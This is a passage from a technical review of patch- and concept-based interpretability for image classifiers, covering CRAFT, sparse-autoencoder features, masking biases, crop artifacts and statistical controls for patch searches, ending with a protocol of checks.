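Each column of $W$ represents a recurring pattern, or concept, and $U$ gives the amount of each concept in each crop. One crop might have 0.8 of a "saw blade" concept and 0.3 of a "tree trunk" concept. For the chain saw class of a ResNet-50, the concepts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) lists clustering, which ACE uses, and this kind of factorization as the two main ways to discover concepts in a network.

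CRAFT can find finer concepts without smaller crops. It selects the 10% of crops that contain the most of one concept and repeats the factorization on an earlier layer, where the network has merged fewer patterns. Crop size and level of detail are therefore separate choices, whereas ACE ties them together. In a test, 73 participants saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with the original concept or the narrower one. They chose the narrower one about 75% of the time.

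CRAFT measures importance with the total Sobol index. The program multiplies the amount of each concept $i$ by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, and records the network's output $Y$. The index is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the multipliers except that of concept $i$. The numerator is how much the output still varies, on average, when only concept $i$ changes. If $Y = 3M_1 + M_2$, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If $Y = M_1 M_2$, so that each concept matters only in the presence of the other, both indices are 0.57. They add up to more than 1 because each includes the joint effect.

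The Sobol index measures the size of an effect but not its direction, so a concept that lowers the class score can rank as high as one that raises it. TCAV records only the direction. Neither method shows whether a concept is exclusive to one class unless the output being explained is the difference between two classes' logits, as Visser and colleagues used for beagles and foxhounds.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions help people predict a network's labels. Participants studied explanations of a biased network that distinguished huskies from wolves, then predicted its labels for new pictures. In the third session, they were right 95.5% of the time with CRAFT, 72.7% with ACE and 62.9% without explanations. Part of CRAFT's lead came from maps that show where each concept occurs in a picture. Without the maps, its users were right 85.1% of the time. In a test with two species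 of fox, CRAFT did not help. Its users averaged 52% over three sessions, compared with 60% for people who had no explanation.

### Patterns that several classes share

Both methods enlarge regions, which changes the scale of their details. Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions*, instead ran whole pictures through VGG16 and ResNet-50. They used a heat map to locate the evidence for the predicted class, cut out windows there, and noted which filters of the last convolutional layer responded most strongly within each window. A filter is a set of units that respond to the same pattern at different positions. For each class, they ranked combinations of filters by multiplying support (how often a combination occurs) by confidence (the share of its occurrences that belong to the class).

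Some combinations of filters were shared by several classes. One pair in ResNet-50 responded to Siberian huskies, Alaskan malamutes, Eskimo dogs and Greater Swiss Mountain dogs. Another group responded mostly to fish but also to ambulances. Switching off about ten of the selected filters per class lowered average accuracy from 71.6% to 45.7% in VGG16 and from 76.1% to 68.6% in ResNet-50, while switching off ten random filters made almost no difference. The selected filters clearly matter, but a filter shared by four dog breeds may mainly help the model recognize a dog rather than its breed.

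### Features from sparse autoencoders

Filters that respond to both fish and ambulances are hard to name, which is one reason many recent studies use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations by combining a few entries from a large dictionary. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each entry, called a feature, tends to stand for a single recurring pattern.

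The autoencoder's features don't come with predefined meanings. To interpret one, researchers run many pictures through the network, sort the patches or pictures by how strongly they activate the feature, and look for what the top ones have in common.

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, built PatchSAE, which has 49,152 features and analyses a late layer of a CLIP vision transformer. It gives each feature a value for every token, so it can mark where in a picture the feature is active. For each feature, they collected the pictures that activated it most and measured how it spread over classes. If $a_c$ is the feature's summed activation for class $c$ in those pictures, the share of that class is

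$$p_c = \frac{a_c}{\sum_k a_k}$$

The feature's label entropy is the entropy of these shares. It is 0 when all the pictures come from one class and 2 bits when four classes contribute equally. Lim and colleagues found that interpretable features with low entropy tended to stand for something distinctive, such as a single class, while those with high entropy stood for a shared style. One feature responded to the printed word "MILK". Many features that were rarely and weakly active had high entropy and no recognizable meaning.

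Lim and colleagues then switched features off and measured CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, which was 64.8% with all features on. Switching off the features most often active for each class cut accuracy sharply. Switching off the same number of random features, or of features common across the whole dataset, had little effect unless the number was large. They conclude that some features carry information critical for telling classes apart. Like the asphalt in the police van example, the dataset-wide features are frequent but don't distinguish classes.

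*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) reports how selective individual features are. The network, a ConvNeXt-Tiny, sorted photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Its last feature layer divides each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, and the autoencoder describes each position with 8,192 features. Sharma inspected the 50 patches that most strongly activated each of 100 features, then chose eight of those features for closer study.

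| Main pattern in the top 50 patches | Most frequent family | Its share |
|---|---|---|
| Flap track fairings (covers under the wing) | A330 | 36% |
| Cockpits of old warplanes | DHC-1 | 78% |
| Windows of commercial airliners | Boeing 737 | 78% |
| Windows of business jets | Gulfstream | 90% |
| Struts between biplane wings | DH-82 | 98% |
| Rear landing gear | Boeing 737 | 100% |
| Rear landing gear strut | Dash 8 | 100% |
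| Wing and area near the engine | Boeing 747 | 100% |

These shares can't represent all 8,192 features, because Sharma chose these eight partly for being easy to interpret. The 50 patches also aren't 50 independent examples. The test set has about 1,000 pictures, or 14 per family on average, so 50 patches from one family will usually include several from the same picture.

The names are also approximate. The Boeing 737 feature named "rear landing gear" also responded to areas around the engine, and Sharma notes that none of the eight features responded cleanly to a single part. If a feature responds to several parts of the Boeing 737 and to no other aircraft, it may represent the Boeing 737 more than it represents landing gear.

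### How people name what a feature represents

Recognizing that patches belong together is easier than agreeing on a name for them. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people six image segments at a time, five from one ACE group and one intruder, and the participants found the intruder 99% of the time. When people described a group in one word, an average of 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Both answers fit a picture of a face, but they imply different things about what the network has learned.

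Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, studied naming on a larger scale. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people. For each feature, participants saw a computer-generated image that activates it, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heat maps showing where it activates. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new picture. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence.

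To score a description, Colin and colleagues cut a 96-pixel crop around the strongest response in each of the nine photographs and used CLIP to measure how well the text matched the crops. The median score ranged from 0.253 for SigLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, to 0.274 for a small transformer trained on labelled pictures. Chance was 0.19. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, but those features had the lowest click scores and the least agreement between descriptions.

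Colin and colleagues then rescored 4,470 descriptions with crops of other sizes.

| Crop width in pixels | Share of a 224-pixel picture's area | Correlation with the 96-pixel scores |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8% | 0.910 |
| 96 | 18% | – |
| 128 | 33% | 0.970 |
| 160 | 51% | 0.945 |

The six models ranked in the same order at every size, so the comparison between them does not depend on the choice of 96 pixels. The result doesn't show whether people would give a feature the same name at every patch size, because only CLIP's input changed. The participants had already written their descriptions while looking at the full photographs and heat maps. Some correlation was also to be expected, because the crops shared a centre and each larger one contained all of the smaller ones.

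One example suggests that crop size affects which name seems best. When CLIP compared two descriptions of a feature with full photographs, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312. With crops, the scores were 0.261 and 0.290, which favoured the more specific name. A wide view makes the name of the whole object fit well, even if the feature responds only to the eyes. To measure the effect on people, an experimenter could show the same feature to several groups, using a different crop size for each, and compare the names they give.

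Features that respond to small areas of an image appear easier to name. Across the six models, the more concentrated the responses were, the better the descriptions matched the crops, with a correlation of 0.99. With so few models, some other difference between them could explain this, but the result fits the stingray example, since a diffuse response leaves it unclear which part of the picture to name.

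### What the top patches leave out

The main objection to naming a feature from its top patches is that they are a tiny and unusual sample. In the aircraft study, 1,000 test pictures with 49 positions each give 49,000 patches, and the top 50 are 0.1% of them. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 in 50 patches, all from Boeing 737s, and an activation of 1 in another 950, of which 190 show 737s. The top 50 patches suggest that the feature responds only to 737s, but across all 1,000 patches, 737s account for 290 of the 1,050 units of activation, or 28%.

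A strong response to a single picture usually affects the network more than a weak one, but in this example the weaker responses contribute 950 units in total and the strong ones only 100. It is better to sample patches from the whole range of activations and calculate selectivity separately for weak, medium and strong responses. If the same name fits all three, the top patches were a fair guide. Testing a name on new pictures also helps, and the clicking task of Colin and colleagues does this for location.

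A top patch may also show only part of what activated the feature. When Sharma blurred only the patch, the feature's activation fell by 0.310 on average. Blurring the 3 × 3 block of positions around it lowered the activation by 1.578, about five times as much. A name based on the central patch alone could therefore miss what the feature responds to.

The effect on the label was similar. Blurring the single patch lowered the correct class's logit by 0.478, while blurring the block lowered it by 4.503 and changed 22% of the labels. Blurring a random block of the same size changed 4.5% of the labels. Yet switching off the feature at all 49 positions lowered the logit by only 0.098 and changed no labels. The top patches did lead to regions that mattered, but the named feature alone provided little of the evidence. Sharma suggests that the network spreads the evidence over several features, so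 removing one at a time may understate the importance of the broader pattern.

The opposite error is a patch that shows more than the feature needs, such as a crop of a stingray's whole head when the feature responds only to its eyes. CRAFT's maps and PatchSAE's masks narrow the location, but a token in a late layer of a transformer also contains information from elsewhere in the picture. A more direct check is to blur the surroundings and the patch in turn and record the feature's activation. If blurring the surroundings lowers the activation substantially, the patch shows too little. If half of the patch can be blurred without lowering the activation, the patch shows too much, and the name should describe the other half.

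## When patch probes mislead

The way an experimenter presents a patch can hide evidence of the class or add evidence that isn't in the patch. Researchers have studied these faults by changing how they prepare a picture and checking whether the network's answers change.

### Enlarged crops

Convolutional networks have no built-in ability to recognize an object at a new size, so they depend on the sizes that occur in training. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* that sizes already differ between ordinary training and testing. Training programs usually cut a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of a photograph's area and resize it to 224 × 224 pixels. Test programs resize the whole photograph to 256 pixels and cut a 224-pixel square from its centre. If a square training crop spans a share $\sigma$ of a square photograph's side, the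 object's size in testing relative to training is

$$\frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}} = \sigma \cdot \frac{256}{224}$$

Since $\sigma$ varies from 0.28 to 1, objects appear on average about 80% as large in testing as in training, and at the extreme about a third as large. Touvron and colleagues measured the effect by training a ResNet-50 on 224-pixel inputs and testing it at other sizes.

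| Width of the test input in pixels | 64 | 128 | 224 | 288 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.4% | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.4% | 76.6% |

Accuracy was highest near 280 pixels, the width at which objects are on average as large as in training. It was low at 64 pixels both because objects were smaller than in training and because a smaller picture contains less detail. Going from 288 to 448 pixels loses no detail, so the 1.8-point drop in accuracy must come from the larger scale and its effects inside the network.

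Enlarging a 56-pixel crop to 224 pixels in a patch probe makes everything four times as large as in the standard test. Even the smallest training crops make it only about three times as large, and crops that small are rare. If the areas of training crops are spread evenly between 8% and 100% of the photograph, only about 2% of the crops cover less than a tenth of it.

Enlarging a crop also blurs it, and Touvron and colleagues did not measure the effect of the blur separately. An experimenter can test blur alone by shrinking a whole picture to 56 pixels and enlarging it again, which keeps objects at their usual size. An unresized crop, like those Srivastava and colleagues used as a control, tests the effect of object size alone, because its objects are unusually large but still sharp.

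Many convolutional networks also accept small patches without enlargement, but this changes the values that reach the last layer. ResNet-50 normally averages each feature over a 7 × 7 grid, while a 64-pixel input leaves only a 2 × 2 grid. Averages over four positions are more extreme than averages over 49, and the classifier has not learned to handle such values. Touvron and colleagues found that the share of zeros rose from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the share of values above 2 from 1.2% to 11.9%.

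One remedy is to retrain the last layers briefly at the new size, which raised accuracy with 320-pixel inputs from 78.3% to 79.8%. In a patch probe, however, the scores would then measure the retrained network rather than the original.

Vision transformers have a related problem with crops enlarged beyond the trained input size. Each token distributes a total attention weight of 1 over all tokens, so adding tokens spreads the weight more thinly. In *Spread Too Thin*, Bruce (2026) reports that the accuracy of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, fell from 79.9% to 41.2% when the input grew from 224 to 896 pixels, which raises the number of image tokens from 196 to 3,136. To counter this, Bruce multiplied the scores that determine attention by $\ln N / \ln N_{\text{train}}$, where $N$ is the number of tokens and $N_{\text{train}}$ is the number at the trained input size. At 16 times the trained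 number of tokens, this recovered a median of only 23% of the accuracy that 11 networks had lost on enlarged crops, so it is safer to keep the input at its trained size.

### Hidden pixels as evidence

Leaving the patch in place and covering everything else avoids having to enlarge it, but the network may treat the cover as part of the scene. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs and recorded ResNet-50's labels. When a quarter of each picture was black, most of the labels that changed had little to do with the original ones. At half, the labels shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Jain and colleagues call these distortions missingness bias.

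With a vision transformer, the experimenter can delete the tokens of the hidden area instead of filling it with a colour. This is done after the network has added a position code to each token, so the remaining tokens keep their places. ViT-S, a small vision transformer tested this way, usually kept its original label even when large parts of the picture were missing, and when the label changed, the new one was typically related. When various parts of a flatworm photograph were removed, ViT-S predicted "flatworm" and "sea slug", while ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling".

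This comparison changes both the network and the way of hiding pixels, so Jain and colleagues also retrained the networks on pictures with half of the squares missing. Retraining made ResNet-50's labels much more stable but hardly affected the transformer, so unfamiliar input was probably ResNet-50's main problem. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows other pictures that transformers label correctly after tokens are removed but ResNet-50 mislabels after masking, though these are only examples.

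Token deletion can only remove whole tokens, so the patch must follow the token grid. A 48-pixel patch leaves at most 9 of 196 image tokens, so attention that normally spreads over all of them falls on those few. Bruce tested only increases in the number of tokens, so his results don't show how much this matters.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) developed a counterpart for convolutional networks, called layer masking, in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Layer masking passes a map of the visible positions through the network along with the picture. Before each convolution, it sets the hidden positions to zero, then fills a strip of them along the border with averages of neighbouring visible values. For example, a hidden position in the strip whose visible neighbours have values of 4, 6 and 8 gets a 6. This avoids a hard edge that edge detectors would respond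 to.

The layer then computes its output as usual, and an output position counts as visible if its window contained at least one visible input. Where a ResNet-50 shortcut connection rejoins the main path, a position stays visible only if it is visible on both paths. The final averaging step uses only visible positions. If 9 of 49 positions are visible and a feature averages 2 across them, layer masking gives 2, while averaging over all 49 with zeros for the hidden ones would give 0.37.

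With layer masking, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet when up to half of the 16-pixel squares were hidden at random. The table shows its average accuracy as the hidden share rose from none to all of the image. A separate set of heat maps identified the squares most relevant to the class.

| Method | Random order | Most relevant squares first | Least relevant squares first |
|---|---|---|---|
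| Black | 18.1% | 34.0% | 58.2% |
| Grey | 24.0% | 37.4% | 62.1% |
| Layer masking | 57.7% | 48.4% | 70.3% |

With black or grey squares, hiding random parts did more damage than hiding the most relevant parts first, so the score did not depend only on the remaining evidence. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that the most relevant squares tend to form one connected area, while randomly chosen squares are scattered and resemble a maze or crossword. With layer masking, hiding the most relevant parts first did more damage, as expected. However, the 70% figure for layer masking is for pictures that are still half visible, and a probe with a 56-pixel patch hides 94% of the picture.

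### Masks that reveal the class

The outline of a hidden area can also help a network identify the object. If an experimenter covers a pair of sunglasses exactly, the black area has the shape of sunglasses. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi compared two masks of equal area. One covered the object exactly, and they made the other by cutting the first into quarters and moving each to the opposite corner. The broken mask leaves parts of the object visible, so it should give higher accuracy. For classes such as sunglasses and obelisk, this advantage was much smaller with black or grey masks than with layer masking, which suggests that the network was using the outline of the intact mask.

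The colour of the mask can also suggest the wrong class. Under black masks, the network often labelled the prairie grouse, a brown bird, as a black grouse. Training with grey rectangles pasted over the pictures made ResNet-50 far more tolerant of grey areas, but the model still used the mask's shape to identify some classes.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of a mask alone can carry enough class information to distort a test based on removing pixels. Pixel sets of any shape are more exposed to this problem than a square window, which avoids most of it by having the same outline for every class. However, Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that even a rectangle might suggest a box or crate.

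In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) measure the bias from how often the network chooses each class. If $p_k$ is the share of whole pictures that it assigns to class $k$, and $q_k$ the share of masked ones, the bias is

$$B = \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Suppose a network labels half of a set of brain scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but labels 90% of the same scans "healthy" once they are masked. Then $B$ = 0.1 ln 0.2 + 0.9 ln 1.8 = 0.37. If the shares had stayed the same, $B$ would be 0, but that wouldn't prove that masking is harmless, because equal numbers of errors in each direction also leave the shares unchanged.

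Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by multiplying the network's logits for a masked image by a matrix and adding a constant for each class. They choose the matrix and constants so that the result matches the network's label for the whole image. On medical data, this often reduced the bias more than retraining the network did.

The correction is less suitable for patch probes. Because it is trained to reproduce whole-picture labels, it may extract class information from the logits that the network's own decision doesn't use. With 1,000 classes, its matrix would also have a million entries, which Sridhar and colleagues warn could cause overfitting.

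### Crops without the labelled object

Experimenters usually score a crop against the label of the whole picture, but the labelled object may not be in the crop. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a photograph labelled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence, which are ImageNet classes too.

To find out how often crops miss the object, researchers drew 100 random crops from each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using the standard training method. They compared each crop with the box marking the labelled object. About 8% of the crops did not overlap the box at all. Only 23.5% had an intersection-over-union above 50%, meaning that the crop and box shared more than half of the total area they covered.

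The second figure can exaggerate the problem. If an ox fills the whole picture, a crop showing a quarter of it has an intersection-over-union of only 25%, even though the crop shows only ox. The 8% is easier to interpret, and it is probably too low for patch probes, because training crops cover more than half of the picture on average and smaller crops miss the object more often.

When a crop from a picture labeled "ox" shows only a barn, the probe counts the correct answer "barn" as an error because it scores the crop against the picture's label. If the network answers "ox", the probe has found a real learned association, since training on random crops rewards that answer whenever a crop of an ox picture shows only the barn.

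Yun and colleagues labeled each crop separately. They removed the last averaging step from EfficientNet-L2, a strong classifier, so that it produced class scores for a 15 × 15 grid over each picture. They based each crop's labels on the scores for the area it covered. ResNet-50 reached 78.9% accuracy when trained with these labels, compared with 77.5% with the original ones. Labels that allowed several classes but ignored the crop's position gave 78.5%, and labels that used the position but named only one class gave 78.4%.

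This method is riskier for a probe because the grid scores come from another network, which may also associate barns with oxen. A safer control is to have people mark the object and to report separate scores for crops inside it, across its border and outside it. For smaller samples, people can label each crop directly.

### Traces of the lens

Even a patch without a recognizable object can show where in the photograph it came from. Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020) tested this in *Dissecting Image Crops* with about 700,000 high-resolution photographs from Flickr. They divided each photograph into a 4 × 4 grid and trained a network to guess which cell a patch came from. Each patch was 96 pixels wide, about 5% of the picture's width. The network was right about 21% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance.

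Some of the clues come from the lens. In chromatic aberration, the lens magnifies each colour by a slightly different amount, so edges get green or purple fringes whose direction depends on where the lens centre is. In vignetting, the picture darkens towards its borders, so a patch of plain sky is a little darker on one side. When Van Hoorick and Vondrick added small amounts of either effect to test pictures, the network's guesses improved, which is good evidence that the network used these effects. The network did best on detailed patches, where fringes are visible, and worst on smooth or blurry ones.

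A patch's position could help a classifier if classes differ in how their pictures are arranged. Suppose the empty sky is mostly near the borders in photographs of aircraft but near the centre in photographs of kites. Vignetting could then help the network distinguish two patches of the same blue, and a patch probe would seem to show that the network recognizes an aircraft sky. Van Hoorick and Vondrick did not test whether object classifiers do this. Shrinking photographs to 256 pixels, as ImageNet programs do, should also weaken fringes only a pixel or two wide.

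Van Hoorick and Vondrick list several ways researchers counter such clues, including converting images to greyscale and blurring only the colour information. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a network guessed the positions of patches. In the 10% of pictures where it did best, its guesses were on average 31% closer to the truth than chance, but only 13% closer once the researchers removed colour differences between green and magenta.

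Converting patches to greyscale removes colour fringes, but it also removes colour that may be real evidence for the class. Blurring only the colour smears the fringes but keeps a canary yellow. It doesn't remove vignetting, so the experimenter should also compare each patch with patches from the same position in pictures of other classes.

### Chance hits in a large search

Besides these faults in individual patches, searching for the best patch can turn up correct labels by chance. A 56-pixel window has 169 × 169 = 28,561 positions in a 224-pixel picture. Suppose none of these patches contains any class evidence, and the network has a one-in-a-thousand chance of labelling each one correctly. A search through every position would still find about 29 correctly labelled patches on average.

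Neighbouring windows share most of their pixels, so chance hits would tend to cluster, which makes them look more convincing. The average would still be 29 per picture, but some pictures would have many more and others none. Moving the window in steps of 56 pixels leaves only 16 positions and an average of 0.016 chance hits, but it misses patches that fall between the steps.

The figure of one in a thousand is often too low because a standard classifier has to choose one of its known classes. Its probabilities always add up to 1 across those classes, so one comes first even for a blank wall. A patch of brown fur may contain nothing specific to a breed, but if it narrows the choice to 100 kinds of dog, a random pick among them is right 1% of the time, which would produce about 286 hits.

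Networks also favour certain labels for strange input, as the mazes and crosswords showed, so the rate of chance hits differs between classes. If a network labels 5% of all uninformative patches "maze", a picture of a maze would have about 1,428 chance hits and a picture of a teapot perhaps none.

Brain researchers ran into the same problem in 2009, when a team scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people and found "active" spots in its brain. The team had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should repeat their analysis where the supposed mechanism cannot exist and compare the results with their original findings.

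For a patch search, this means repeating the whole search for, say, the best "beagle" patch in pictures without beagles. If $b$ of $B$ such pictures contain a patch that scores at least as high as the best one in the beagle picture, a standard estimate of the probability of such a result by chance is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}$$

If the best patch in one of 99 comparison pictures scores at least as high for beagle as the best patch in the original, $p$ is 0.02. A value below 0.05 requires at least 20 comparison pictures. Comparing the best patch from each picture controls for the number of positions. The comparison pictures should resemble the original in everything but the beagle, because pictures of blank walls, for example, would be too easy to outscore.

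One can also search with a network whose weights are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such comparisons but calls passing them a low bar. In *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023) calculate the reliability of a highlighted region, accounting for the fact that the network selected it. They prove that their method controls the probability of false positives.

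### Repeated training runs and removal

A result can pass all these checks and still hold for only one trained network. Carter and colleagues' pixel subsets, for example, transferred poorly to a second network of the same design. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) reports another kind of variation, in a popular shortcut that avoids cutting patches. The shortcut runs the whole picture through a vision transformer and applies the final classifier to each patch token, as if the output were that location's class score.

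Schaffer and colleagues measured how often object tokens scored higher on average than background tokens. They did in 98.4% of pictures for ViT-B/16, but in only 1.4% for DeiT-S/16 and 4.3% for CLIP-L/14. Almost all the classifiers tested were more than 88% accurate, so poor classification did not cause the reversed maps, in which the background scores higher. In controlled experiments, the task and the data affected only how likely a training run was to produce normal or reversed maps.

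Some measurements vary less. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares models by how they rank the regions of a picture. Most of its correlations remained highly stable when the researchers retrained ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 from different random starting points. Rankings summarized over many pictures may be steadier than individual maps, but the only way to check a given probe is to repeat the training.

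Removing a patch tests whether it matters when the rest of the picture is present, but this test can also suffer from missingness bias. Jain and colleagues demonstrated this with LIME, which hides different combinations of regions to estimate how much each one matters. They removed the regions that LIME ranked highest for a network and counted how often the network's label changed. For comparison, they also removed random regions and the regions chosen for two other networks, one from a second training run of the same design and one with a different design.

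For ResNet-50, all four choices changed the label about equally often, so the test couldn't distinguish a real explanation from a random one. LIME's choice of regions also depended strongly on the fill colour, and across eight colours, the top regions agreed little more than random ones would. For the transformer with deleted tokens, the network's own regions had the largest effect, followed by those from the second training run.

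Another version of the test removes the pixels that a heat map highlights from every image in a dataset, then measures accuracy, sometimes after retraining the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) shows that blurring a heat map often improves its score on one such test, although blurring adds no information about the network. The shape of the removed area therefore affects the result, so a fair comparison removes areas of the same size and shape.

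### A protocol of controls

An experimenter who wants to claim that a certain kind of patch is evidence for a class could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the class, its rivals, the patch sizes and the scoring rule in advance. Set aside some of the pictures and don't use them to search for patches.
2. Score each patch in several presentations: enlarged, cut from a larger original, and left in place with black, grey and blurred surroundings. Add token deletion or layer masking where the network allows it. Score each empty background as well, to see which classes it favours. If the finding appears in only one presentation, it probably describes that presentation.
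3. Run the same search on pictures of other classes, including similar ones. This shows how high the best patch scores when the class is absent.
4. Compare the selected patches with random patches of equal size from the same pictures, some inside the object and some outside. If random patches score almost as high, the evidence is not confined to the selected places.
5. Use the pictures set aside to test whether new patches of the same kind also score high, since luck inflates the scores of selected patches.
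6. Repeat the search on several networks that differ only in their random starting point and the order of their training pictures. Report how many of them show the effect, not only the average.
7. Hide the patch in the whole picture and measure how far the class's logit falls relative to its rivals' logits. Do the same with random patches of equal size and shape, and with several ways of hiding them. If the selected patch has no larger effect, hide similar patches together as well, because the evidence may be redundant.
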